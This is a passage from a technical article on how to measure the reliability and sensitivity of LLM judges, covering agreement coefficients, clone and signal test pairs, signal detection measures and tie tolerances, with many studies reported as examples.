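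AC1 also needs its own scale of interpretation. Landis and Koch's labels, from "slight" to "almost perfect", were meant for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied them to AC1 in a study of psychiatric diagnoses. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a wide margin. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

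### A perfect kappa for the always-first judge

Kappa can also be 1 for a judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of content. Suppose an evaluator randomly selects 50 of 100 pairs to show P first, shows Q first on the rest, and keeps those orders for the retest. In both runs, the judge picks P on the selected 50 pairs and Q on the other 50. The verdicts vary between pairs and repeat perfectly, so kappa is 1, but all the variation comes from the evaluator's random ordering.

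| Comparison between two runs | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot verdicts, same order | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Content verdicts, same random order | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Content verdicts, new random order in each run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Content verdicts, random order and then its reverse | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Content verdicts, P always first and then Q always first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a judge always picks the response shown first, only a comparison across swapped orders exposes this clearly, with a kappa of −1, and only if the first run assigns slots at random. If P comes first on every pair in one run and second in the other, the judge picks P throughout the first run and Q throughout the second. No verdicts agree, but none would be expected to agree by chance, so kappa is 0, the same value expected from random verdicts.

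Switching to AC1 wouldn't help with the retest, because AC1 is also 1 when the order stays the same. Krippendorff's alpha wouldn't help either, which is how Qwen 3 8B could have both the highest retest score and the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study.

### Intraclass correlation for scores

For numerical scores, the usual counterpart of kappa is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form,

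$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the average scores of different answers and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same answer. The always-7 judge has no variance of either kind, so its ICC is 0/0. If its scores occasionally moved to 6 or 8 at random, the ICC would be 0.

In the earlier example of ten answers, the compressed judge has higher raw agreement than the wide judge because it repeats its exact score more than twice as often. But its ICC is lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.93.

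But the ICC also depends on which answers the judge scores. The wide judge's impression of any answer can be a point too high or too low. Its ICC is 0.93 on all ten answers, 0.65 on the four with qualities from 4 to 7, and 0.27 on the two with qualities 5 and 6. The ICC falls because the answers in the smaller sets are closer in quality, so the same noise accounts for more of the total variance. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is noisy, that it hedges its scores, or that the answers are nearly equal in quality.

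### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a verdict reveals about which item the judge saw. Write $V$ for the verdict and $X$ for the item. Then

$$I(V;X)=H(V)-H(V\mid X).$$

$H(V)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of verdicts pooled across all items. $H(V\mid X)$ is the average entropy of repeated verdicts on the same item. The difference, $H(V) - H(V\mid X)$, measures how much of the variation in verdicts depends on the item.

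Entropy is 0 bits when the verdict never changes and 1 bit when two verdicts are equally likely. A constant judge has a mutual information of $0-0=0$, and a judge that tosses a coin has $1-1=0$. A judge that ties at random on 98% of calls has an entropy of 0.14 bits both across items and within them, so its mutual information is also 0. Mutual information is more convenient than kappa here because it is defined for a constant judge.

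The definition of an item matters for slot preferences. Suppose each answer is better on half of the pairs, and the better answer comes first half the time:

| Judge | Slot verdicts, each ordered prompt is an item | Content verdicts, one fixed order per pair | Content verdicts, both orders pooled for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
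| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The retest trap also affects the middle column. The always-first judge gets a full bit because its content verdict shows which answer the evaluator put first. Using slot verdicts or pooling both orders of each pair avoids the problem. None of these methods detects a wrong standard, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer could also score 1.

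Estimating mutual information requires many repeated calls per item. With two calls per item, a judge that picks between two verdicts by coin toss gives matching verdicts on half the items, and those items appear to have an entropy of 0. The average within-item entropy is then 0.5 bits instead of 1, so the judge seems to provide half a bit of information. With only one call per item, all the variation between verdicts would look like information.

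### Kappa against human labels

Norman and colleagues also used kappa to compare judges with human labels, which tests accuracy rather than consistency. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 judges, a gap they call "kappa deflation". Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, and its raw agreement was 0.849.

They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because MT-Bench has three possible labels. But correcting 0.849 for chance agreement of one-third gives 0.77, not 0.51. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, whereas kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw agreement of about 67% on all pairs. On that estimate, about half of the 34-point gap comes from including ties and half from correcting for chance.

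The gap averaged about 10 points on RewardBench, where the labels are balanced and humans never declare ties. This is close to what the chance correction alone would produce. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5 and the gap is 1 minus raw agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 94.4% of the labels, which implies a gap of 5.6 points, and the reported gap was 5.8.

Kappa is still useful here because a judge that returned the same label for every item would score 0 as long as the human labels varied, even if that label was the most common one. But a kappa value doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another. Kappa values for the same 21 judges ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench.

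### Coefficients that describe the sample

Zhu argued in September 2026 that some reliability coefficients may reveal more about the answers than about the judge. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers consistently. For $K$ yes-or-no items,

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers marked "yes" on item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. A judge that always says "yes" has no variance in its totals, so the formula again gives 0/0.

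Zhu constructed short science answers that each contained a known subset of ten claims, so the correct verdicts were certain. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong on the 180 answers for which it gave readable output. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and would have been 0.523 for a judge that made no mistakes, so a value of 0.52 here doesn't show that the judge was mediocre.

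The close match is partly a coincidence. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised KR-20 again. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate and a wide range of answers had about the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate and a narrower range (0.457 and 0.451).

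Zhu argues more broadly that testing one judge with one prompt can't show how much variation the judge itself contributes. Repeating the same request doesn't solve this. In an earlier pilot on 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores in both runs, which would produce a perfect retest coefficient however good or bad the judging was. Zhu recommends testing several wordings of the instructions or, if correct labels exist, also computing each coefficient on those labels.

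Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the prompt. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the properties of exam questions. In their version, prompts take the place of questions and the answers being judged take the place of students. Each answer $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and the chance that prompt $p$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

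$$P(Y_{pj}\geq k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})]}.$$

The parameter $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply scores respond to quality under that prompt, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more becomes as likely as not. They fit the model to scores from the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculate marginal reliability:

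$$\rho=\frac{v}{v+u}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the estimated qualities across answers, and $u$ is the remaining uncertainty about each answer's quality, expressed as a variance and averaged over the answers. In principle, a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0, because its scores would contain no information about how the answers differed. Choi and colleagues treat values above 0.7 as acceptable and take a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

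Zhu objects that $\rho$, like KR-20, falls when the answers are similar in quality. Choi and colleagues' results fit this. When seven judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, their $\rho$ values were all between 0.34 and 0.53, while nearly all their values for the other four criteria on the same dataset were at least 0.7. It is more likely that most replies were about equally understandable than that all seven models lacked a basic ability on this one criterion, although a shared habit of giving the same score could produce the same result.

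The choice of scale also affects $\rho$. On three other criteria for the same replies, $\rho$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a 3-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 with a 5-point scale. GPT-4o's value for naturalness was 0.57 with the 3-point scale, which fails the 0.7 threshold, and 0.95 with the 5-point scale.

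## Test pairs that should tie and test pairs that should not

When a judge's verdicts hardly vary, an agreement coefficient doesn't show whether the judge ignores the answers or the answers are about equal. An evaluator can find out by testing the judge on pairs whose correct verdict is known in advance.

An exact clone puts the same answer in both slots, so the only correct verdict is a tie. It catches a judge that invents preferences. A signal pair contains one answer that is better, by construction or according to a trusted label, so the correct verdict is that answer in either slot. It catches a judge that ties or guesses regardless of content. On the ice question, an evaluator could show answer P beside a copy of itself, then P beside Q in both orders:

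| Judge | Names a winner on clones | Picks P on the signal pair | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tie | 0% | 0% | Signal pairs |
| Always first | 100% | 50% | Both |
| Always 7 | 0% | 0% | Signal pairs |

If P always came first, as the preferred answer does in the standard RewardBench loader, only the clones would catch the always-first judge.

A judge can easily pass either half of the test alone, and averaging the two scores hides its failure on the other half. On Chen and colleagues' measures of invariance and sensitivity, a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after any edit both average 0.5. Subtracting error rates from success rates works better. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) plants outdated clauses in some answers and subtracts the false-alarm rate on matched correct answers from the catch rate, so a judge that flags everything and one that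 flags nothing both score 0 (1 − 1 and 0 − 0).

*RewardBench 2* (2025) applies a similar test to scores. Its "Ties" subset contains questions with several correct answers. The result depends partly on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and partly on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The always-7 judge fails because its margin and spread are both zero.

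### Why exact clones are not enough

A judge could pass every test with exact clones by checking whether the two texts are identical, and ignore quality whenever they aren't. Zhao and colleagues found something close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on all 1,200 calls with identical answers, and DeepSeek V4-Flash tied on all 400. They then attached source labels and repeated evidence to one of two otherwise equal answers. With a plain prompt, Claude picked the answer with citations on 50.9% of calls and DeepSeek on 47.2%. GPT-5.5, which they didn't test on clones, picked it on 85.8%.

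Evaluators therefore also need pairs of equally good answers in different words. These are harder to build, because a change of wording can alter the content. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims with filler, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence doesn't support. On 67.4% of 46 items, most annotators thought the padding or elaboration had changed the strength of the claim. A filter for such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but Chen and colleagues still excluded edits that added length, because the annotators disagreed about them so often.

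### The dark-current study

In June 2026, Usami and colleagues defined a judge's "dark current" as the share of calls on which it names a winner even though a tie is allowed and it has nothing to choose between, because both answers are empty, contain only spaces, or contain the same text. The term comes from engineering, where it means the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

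Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B each received 40 calls of each kind. Neither Qwen judge ever named a winner. Llama did so on 80 of 120 calls, a dark current of 0.667. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the 80 calls with blank answers reused the same prompt and so amount to little more than one or two observations. Those calls alone could account for every winner Llama named. Clones of real answers are a better test than blank answers.

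To measure discrimination, Usami and colleagues built sets of answers with known quality gaps. Each of ten tasks had five required elements. The lowest-quality answer contained none of them, and each subsequent answer kept everything in the previous one and added one more element. A pair's gap is the number of extra elements in the better answer, from 1 to 5. The success rate is the share of calls, across both answer orders, in which the judge picks the better answer. Ties count as failures.

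A judge's detection threshold here is the smallest gap at which its success rate reaches 75%, after the results are smoothed so that the rate never falls as the gap grows. Both Qwen judges reached 75% at a gap of 1, the smallest tested. Llama succeeded on 61% of calls at that gap and needed a gap of 4 to reach 75%.

The earlier model of a judge that follows the slot on some pairs and judges the rest correctly helps to interpret these figures. If it judges a share $d$ correctly, its success rate is

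$$\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

A rate of 0.75 means that the content decides half the pairs. Llama's 0.61 corresponds to 22%.

Usami and colleagues kept the lengths within about 7% of each other, but in the ladder's easiest pairs, which have a gap of 5, the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks. This is a flaw because a judge that always preferred the shorter answer would get all of those pairs right.

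### Splitting preferences between equal answers

Usami and colleagues also used 60 pairs of equally complete answers in different words, the pairs from the earlier Llama example. They call the share of calls with a winner the raw false preference rate. A high rate could mean that the judge reacts to wording or that it follows the slot, so they split it up:

$$\text{raw rate}=\frac{C+B+U/2}{N}.$$

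The letters mean the same as in the swap test: $C$ for the same answer twice, $B$ for the same slot twice and $U$ for one winner and one tie, out of $N$ pairs. Usami and colleagues call the last kind a one-sided commitment. It contributes only one winner in two calls, so it counts half. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One-sided | Tie twice | Raw rate |
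|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.258 |

Nearly all of Llama's preferences depended on which slot an answer was in, although the raw rate alone makes it appear to react to every change of wording. An evaluator could cancel most of these preferences by combining the verdicts from the two orders, but a stable preference for one answer's wording would remain.

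Qwen2.5-14B has almost the same raw rate, but its preferences are harder to interpret. Usami and colleagues describe them as a mixture of stable and positional preferences. Coin tosses would produce about the same split, so the 27 stable preferences aren't good evidence that the wording influenced this judge.

Qwen2.5-32B never picked the same answer twice. Its swap consistency on these pairs was 57%, all of it from ties, which are correct here.

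### What stricter wording changed

Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, which told it to tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length:

| Measure | Original prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw false preference rate, equal answers | 0.258 | 0 |
| Swap consistency, equal answers | 57% | 100% |
| Success at a gap of 1 | 0.940 | 0.500 |
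| Ties at a gap of 1 | 0.060 | 0.500 |
| Success at a gap of 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After the change, the judge did better on equal answers, but it also tied on half the calls where one answer had an extra required element. It never picked the worse answer at this gap with either prompt, so every correct verdict it lost became a tie. An evaluator who tested only pairs with the widest gap would have missed this loss.

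### The study of 102 fresh items

A revised version of the paper adds larger tests with two pass thresholds. A judge passes the clone half if its rate of clone preferences is below 0.05, and the signal half if its success rate is above 0.75. In each case, a one-sided 95% confidence limit has to clear the threshold.

The new test used 102 items from *RewardBench 2*, 17 from each of six subsets. Usami and colleagues paired the benchmark's preferred answer with a copy of itself (the clone pair) and with a rejected answer of similar length (the signal pair). They showed the clone pair once and the signal pair in both orders. They ran each comparison with a neutral prompt to pick the better answer and a strict prompt to name a winner only if its advantage was large enough to matter in use. Each of the two judges, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.6, received six calls per item, or 612 in total.

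Neither judge named a winner on any clone with either prompt. Zero out of 102 gives an upper confidence limit of 2.9%, so all four combinations of judge and prompt passed the clone half. A judge that always declared a tie would have produced the same result on clones. But with the strict prompt, both judges missed the success threshold.

In a later run on the same items, gpt-oss failed in the opposite way, missing the clone threshold with the neutral prompt. It must have named a winner at least twice, because one clone preference in 102 gives an upper limit of 4.6%, which passes, and two give 6.0%.

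Another model, Devstral, produced no usable result. It wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the parser rejected, and Usami and colleagues left them as invalid. If the software had recorded them as ties, the clone results would have looked better and the signal results worse.

In a study of computer code, the later judges Qwen3.8, gpt-oss and Nemotron did pass both halves of the test with both prompts. The 96 tasks used functions with a limited set of possible inputs, so the researchers could check every input to establish which programs were equivalent and which were faulty.

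Such results can change easily. In a smaller follow-up on 32 of the tasks, the researchers also showed the judge a third program that it wasn't allowed to choose. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.8's correct ties on equivalent programs fell from 100% to 85.9%, while its success on signal pairs rose from 92.2% to 98.4%. The third program was faulty when shown with equivalent programs and correct when shown with signal pairs, so it may have given the judge different clues.

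An overall pass can also hide a severe failure on one subset. In an extension to 485 items, another judge passed both halves with both prompts. But with the strict prompt, its success rate was 0.377 on the subset that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, where the always-first judge would get 0.5. In a sample split evenly into six subsets, an average of 0.82 on the other five would bring the overall rate up to 0.75.

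### Sensitivity and decision threshold

In signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, a judge may miss real differences for two reasons. It may have low sensitivity, so a real difference produces hardly more evidence than no difference. Or it may have a high decision threshold (the theory's "criterion"), so it declares a tie unless the evidence is strong. This sensitivity differs from Chen and colleagues' measure, which falls when a judge becomes more cautious.

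*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

For a pairwise judge, the hit rate $H$ is the share of calls on signal pairs in which the judge reports a difference, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the same share for pairs of equal answers. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means better sensitivity, and a higher $c$ means a more cautious judge. If a judge reports a difference equally often on both kinds of pair, $d'$ is 0.

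Judges can have similar accuracy and very different thresholds. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Their leniency on borderline items ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

In June, Usami and colleagues concluded that the strict prompt had moved Qwen2.5-32B's threshold without changing its sensitivity. Their two prompts can't establish this. With the original prompt, $H$ was 0.94 at a gap of 1 and $F$ was 0.258, which gives a $d'$ of 2.20. With the strict prompt, $H$ was 0.50 and the judge named no winner in 120 calls on equal answers. If $F$ were exactly 0, $d'$ would be infinite. But the true rate could be slightly above 0, and the conclusion depends on how far:

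| Possible true $F$ with the strict prompt | $d'$ | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 1.87 | Lower |
| 1.4% | 2.20 | None |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | Higher |

All three rates are compatible with the data.

More calls would narrow the range but wouldn't show whether the two prompts have equal sensitivity, because the formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence varies equally on both kinds of pair. If it doesn't, $d'$ can change when only the threshold has moved. Fitting a curve to the hit and false-alarm rates could allow for unequal variation, and equal sensitivity would mean that both prompts share a curve. But each prompt gives only one point, and when the strict prompt lowers both rates, some curve of this kind will pass through both points, so the data can't be used to test whether they share one.

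*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives reasons to take both problems seriously. The study ran three models on factual questions at seven temperatures, in 168,000 trials, and measured how well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The assumption of equal variation failed in all 42 conditions. Raising the temperature was supposed to move only the threshold, but it also improved the separation. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation, rose by between 0.071 and 0.146. These models were answering questions, not judging, but the result shows that a setting that seems to move only the threshold may also change the separation.

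The evaluator can collect several points for each prompt by asking the judge how strong the difference is and then applying different cut-offs to its replies. Chen and colleagues used graded verdicts in this way to draw a curve for each judge.

In their revised paper, Usami and colleagues withdraw the claim that sensitivity was unaffected. In the study of 102 items, they also found evidence that the strict prompt's effect on Qwen2.5 depended on answer order, and they warn against explaining the effect by the threshold alone.

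### Signal pairs without human labels

Signal pairs are easiest to make from code because an evaluator can check a program by running it. For other kinds of answers, an evaluator can plant an error in a good answer. The ladder removes required elements. Zhao and colleagues changed correct final answers to wrong ones or removed a step from the supporting evidence. Chen and colleagues made scientific claims broader or more certain than the evidence allowed, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins".

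However, a planted error may not make the answer worse. Three annotators checked 288 of Chen and colleagues' edits, and a majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of them (85%), but in only 58% of the edits that turned a single observation into a general property. Without this check, a judge that correctly saw no difference would have appeared insensitive. The supposedly correct answer can also contain a mistake. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* repeats its analysis without the supposedly correct answers that were found to be flawed, but only a sample of these answers had been checked.

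Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted contradictions into scientific papers to test AI reviewers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, and all the review systems did worse on real mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) likewise found that errors made by replacing words were substantially easier to detect than 147 errors taken from published corrections. It attributes the gap partly to the background knowledge needed to detect real errors. Passing a test of planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch natural ones, although failing it is still informative.

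### What easy pairs can prove

A judge that recognises an obviously wrong answer may still tie when the difference is smaller. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the pairs mentioned earlier in which both final answers were correct but one left out a necessary step. They used a series of increasingly strict prompts. The table shows how often each judge picked the complete answer with three of them:

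| Judge | Plain prompt | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 43% | 52% |

The last column is an extreme case, because that prompt told the judge to tie if both final answers were correct. The middle column is more worrying, because the "correctness first" prompt explicitly allowed the judge to prefer the more complete answer, yet Claude and DeepSeek each called a tie on more than a fifth of calls and Gemma on 57%. All five judges had picked the complete answer almost every time with the plain prompt, so they could detect the difference.

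Zhao and colleagues report that the commercial judges mostly remained accurate under stricter prompts when one final answer was wrong. But the figures they give, 93.0–98.0%, come from a separate two-step method that removes citations before judging, so they are only indirect evidence that the strict prompts preserved accuracy on easy pairs.

Judges can also miss small differences when they haven't been told to tie. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off for each of seven judges so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges then changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so on 56.1%. The judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

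Easy pairs may matter most for ranking, however, because reversing the best and worst items does more damage than reversing two neighbours. *Pair Difficulty Matters* compared six judges with human rankings of school texts and student essays. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the accuracy of a judge's overall ranking correlated at 0.90 with its swap consistency on pairs that humans ranked far apart, but at 0.25 with its swap consistency on close pairs. Gemma-3-4B picked the same school text in both orders on only 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one.

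The appropriate difficulty therefore depends on what the judge is for. A judge used to rank systems of very different strength needs to succeed mainly on wide gaps, but one used to choose among several answers from the same model needs to succeed on narrow gaps, and passing at a gap of 5 is little evidence that it will. A ladder lets the evaluator report success at each gap, so users can check the range they need.

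## Comparing judges at the same level of decisiveness

Signal pairs need answers of known quality. An evaluator who has only the judges' verdicts can still compare two judges by consistency, but has to account for how often each judge declares a tie. They can report ties separately, leave them out, forbid them, or adjust a threshold until both judges decide the same share of pairs.

### Reporting ties beside consistency

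Zarei and colleagues recommend publishing three figures together: the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree, the share with a stable winner, and the reversal rate among pairs decided in both orders. Their results for GPT-5-mini, with the article shown before the summaries, illustrate why one figure isn't enough:

| Measure | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | 72.9% | 60.8% |
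| Same answer wins twice, out of all pairs | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same answer wins twice, out of pairs decided in both orders | 72.9% | 79.0% |

Without ties, the three measures are identical. When GPT-5-mini could answer "Equal", two of them fell and the third rose. Swap consistency fell because GPT-5-mini often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Allowing ties raised disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

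The opposite pattern appeared when Zarei and colleagues had the judges write an analysis of each summary and then compare the summaries on four separate criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. For GPT-OSS-120b, with the article first, adding the "Equal" option to this protocol raised swap consistency from 59.1% to 88.6%. But the share of comparisons with a stable winner fell from 59.1% to 25.0%, so ties account for the whole improvement. Many of those ties may be correct, because the summaries were very similar, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments to check them against.

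Publishing the tie rate shows how often a judge declares a tie instead of picking a winner, but it may not settle which of two judges is better. Suppose one judge ties on 60% of pairs and has a consistency of 95%, while another ties on 10% and has a consistency of 80%. These figures don't show how consistent the first judge would be if it picked a winner in as many pairs as the second.

### Counting only decided pairs

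An evaluator can remove ties from the calculation by keeping only the pairs on which the judge named a winner in both orders. In the earlier notation, where $C$ counts pairs with the same winner twice and $B$ counts pairs with the same slot twice, this gives

$$\text{consistency on decided pairs} = \frac{C}{C+B}.$$

The always-tie judge can't score well on this measure because it has no decided pairs, so its score is 0/0. The measure also shows that some improvements come only from ties. In the four-criteria protocol with the summaries first, the "Equal" option raised GPT-5-mini's swap consistency from 65.5% to 72.2%, but its consistency on decided pairs fell from 65.5% to 62.8%.

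When ties are excluded from the score, a judge that ties on hard pairs is tested only on the easier ones. For example, half the pairs might be hard, and two judges, if they had to choose, might each pick the same winner twice on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones. If one judge decides every pair, it scores 80%. If the other ties on all the hard pairs, it scores 95%, although it is no better at comparing answers.

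Zarei and colleagues' data suggest that this selection happens in practice, though only weakly. For the three judges that regularly used the "Equal" option, pairs judged a tie in both orders had an average text similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs given a winner in both orders. Similar texts are probably harder to tell apart, though they aren't necessarily equal in quality.

The same kind of selection distorted comparisons of machine-translation metrics, programs that score translations. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied the yearly competition in which researchers compare these metrics with human ratings. For each source sentence, the organisers calculated the correlation between a metric's scores and the human ratings, then averaged the results. If a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation was undefined and that sentence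 was left out of the average.

This rule helped metrics that tied often. MaTESe had a correlation of 0.281 over 773 sentences, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270 over 1,133, but Metric-X scored 0.296 on the 773 sentences that counted for MaTESe. Deutsch and colleagues also showed how to exploit the rule. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, many sentences dropped out and its average correlation rose sharply.

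Comparing two judges only on the pairs they both decide would give them the same test. But the more cautious judge would largely determine which pairs remained, and the comparison would reveal little about the pairs that judge called ties.

### Forcing a choice

Removing the tie option makes every judge decide every pair. For a judge that ties often, this helps show whether it can't detect a difference between the answers or can detect one but ties anyway. If an always-tie judge starts choosing at random, it will pick the same answer in both orders on half the pairs, and if it starts picking the first slot, it will never pick the same answer in both. A judge that had detected differences but tied anyway should be consistent much more often. A change of format can also reveal these preferences without strictly banning ties. When GPT-5 compared answers side by side, it picked the better one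 in most of the pairs that its scores had tied.

Equal answers cause trouble here. Suppose 40% of pairs are truly equal and three judges always pick the better answer on the other 60%. They differ only in what they do when forced to choose between equals:

- One tosses a coin and gets a swap consistency of 80%.
- One picks the first slot and gets 60%.
- One picks the longer answer and gets 100%, provided the lengths always differ.

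All three judges are equally good at recognising a better answer, but the forced test gives the highest score to the one with a stable, irrelevant preference.

Forced verdicts also can't show how many ties a judge would have declared. *BayesJudge* proves this for a single pair. If a judge picks answer P on 60% of forced calls, it might prefer P 60% of the time and Q 40%. It might instead prefer P 20% of the time, see no difference the other 80%, and split those calls evenly. Both judges would pick P at the same rate, so collecting more forced calls wouldn't distinguish them.

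### Varying the tie tolerance

An evaluator can set the threshold for a tie and vary it, instead of choosing between no ties and the judge's own ties. *TrustJudge* includes a tolerance parameter, $\delta$, and counts a pair as a tie if the two answers differ by no more than $\delta$. Depending on the method, the difference is between two scores, two probabilities, or two perplexities, which measure how predictable a text is to the model. The default is 0, and the paper recommends a small positive value.

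To use a tolerance for a consistency test, the evaluator has to apply it to each order separately. *TrustJudge* applies it after combining the two orders, and by then there is only one verdict left to compare. Let $m_i$ be the judge's margin for pair $i$ in one order, for example the probability it gives P minus the probability it gives Q, and let $m'_i$ be the margin for the same pair in the other order. A positive margin favours P in both cases. The share of pairs decided in both orders is

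$$D(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\min(|m_i|,|m'_i|)>\delta\right],$$

and consistency is the share of those pairs on which $m_i$ and $m'_i$ have the same sign. Raising $\delta$ reduces the number of decided pairs, and each value of $\delta$ gives one point on a curve of consistency against the share decided.

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs and two judges, X and Y:

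| Pairs decided | Tolerance for X | Same winner twice, X | Tolerance for Y | Same winner twice, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 78 (78%) | 0 | 85 (85%) |
| 70 | 0.10 | 63 (90%) | 0.40 | 60 (86%) |
| 40 | 0.30 | 39 (98%) | 0.70 | 34 (85%) |

Y is more consistent when both judges decide every pair, but X is more consistent when they decide 70% or 40% of them. X's reversals mostly occur on pairs where its margin is small, so a tolerance removes most of them. Y reverses about as often when its margin is large as when it is small. Y is the more consistent choice for a user who needs a winner on every pair, while X is better for one who can send 30% of pairs to a human reviewer.

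The example also shows why the two judges shouldn't share a tolerance. At 0.30, X decides 40 pairs and Y decides more than 70, because Y tends to report larger margins. *TrustJudge* plots its inconsistency measures against $\delta$ for several judges and methods, and finds that its method's advantage holds across a range of values. But equal values of $\delta$ don't imply equal shares of decided pairs, and gaps in perplexity and probability are in different units. Plotting the results against the share of pairs decided would make the comparison fairer.

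A curve needs graded output, because a judge that returns only "first", "second" or "tie" gives a single point. Zarei and colleagues asked their judges to rate each preference as slight, clear or decisive. An evaluator could draw a rough curve from these ratings by first counting only slight preferences as ties, then counting both slight and clear ones as ties.

### How machine translation set the threshold

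Deutsch and colleagues proposed a similar tolerance in 2023 because some metrics tied far more often than others. On English-to-German translations, Metric-X tied on 0.7% of pairs, while a metric based on GPT-4 tied on 69.6%. Earlier formulas handled these differences badly. One counted every tie as an error if the human scores differed, so breaking MaTESe's ties at random could raise its correlation from −0.459 to about 0.15.

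Their alternative is the share of all pairs that a metric ranks as the human raters do, with a tie counting as correct if the human scores are also tied. This would put metrics that almost never produce ties at a disadvantage, so they add a step called tie calibration. This step tests every possible tolerance for each metric and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Tie calibration works because a metric loses accuracy when it declares a tie that isn't in the human ratings. Choosing the tolerance to maximise swap consistency wouldn't work, because the best value would be wide enough to make every pair a tie. Even with human ratings, weak metrics can score fairly high after tie calibration. Human scores tied on 53% of the English–German pairs, so a metric that always declares a tie had an accuracy of 53.4%. The best metric reached 60.5%, and REUSE, a real metric, did no better than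 always declaring a tie.

The right tolerance can also change with the data. For Chinese–English translation, human scores tied on 23% of pairs in the 2021 data and 41% in the 2022 data, and a tolerance chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the other year's. Judges probably need separate tolerances for different sets of questions too.

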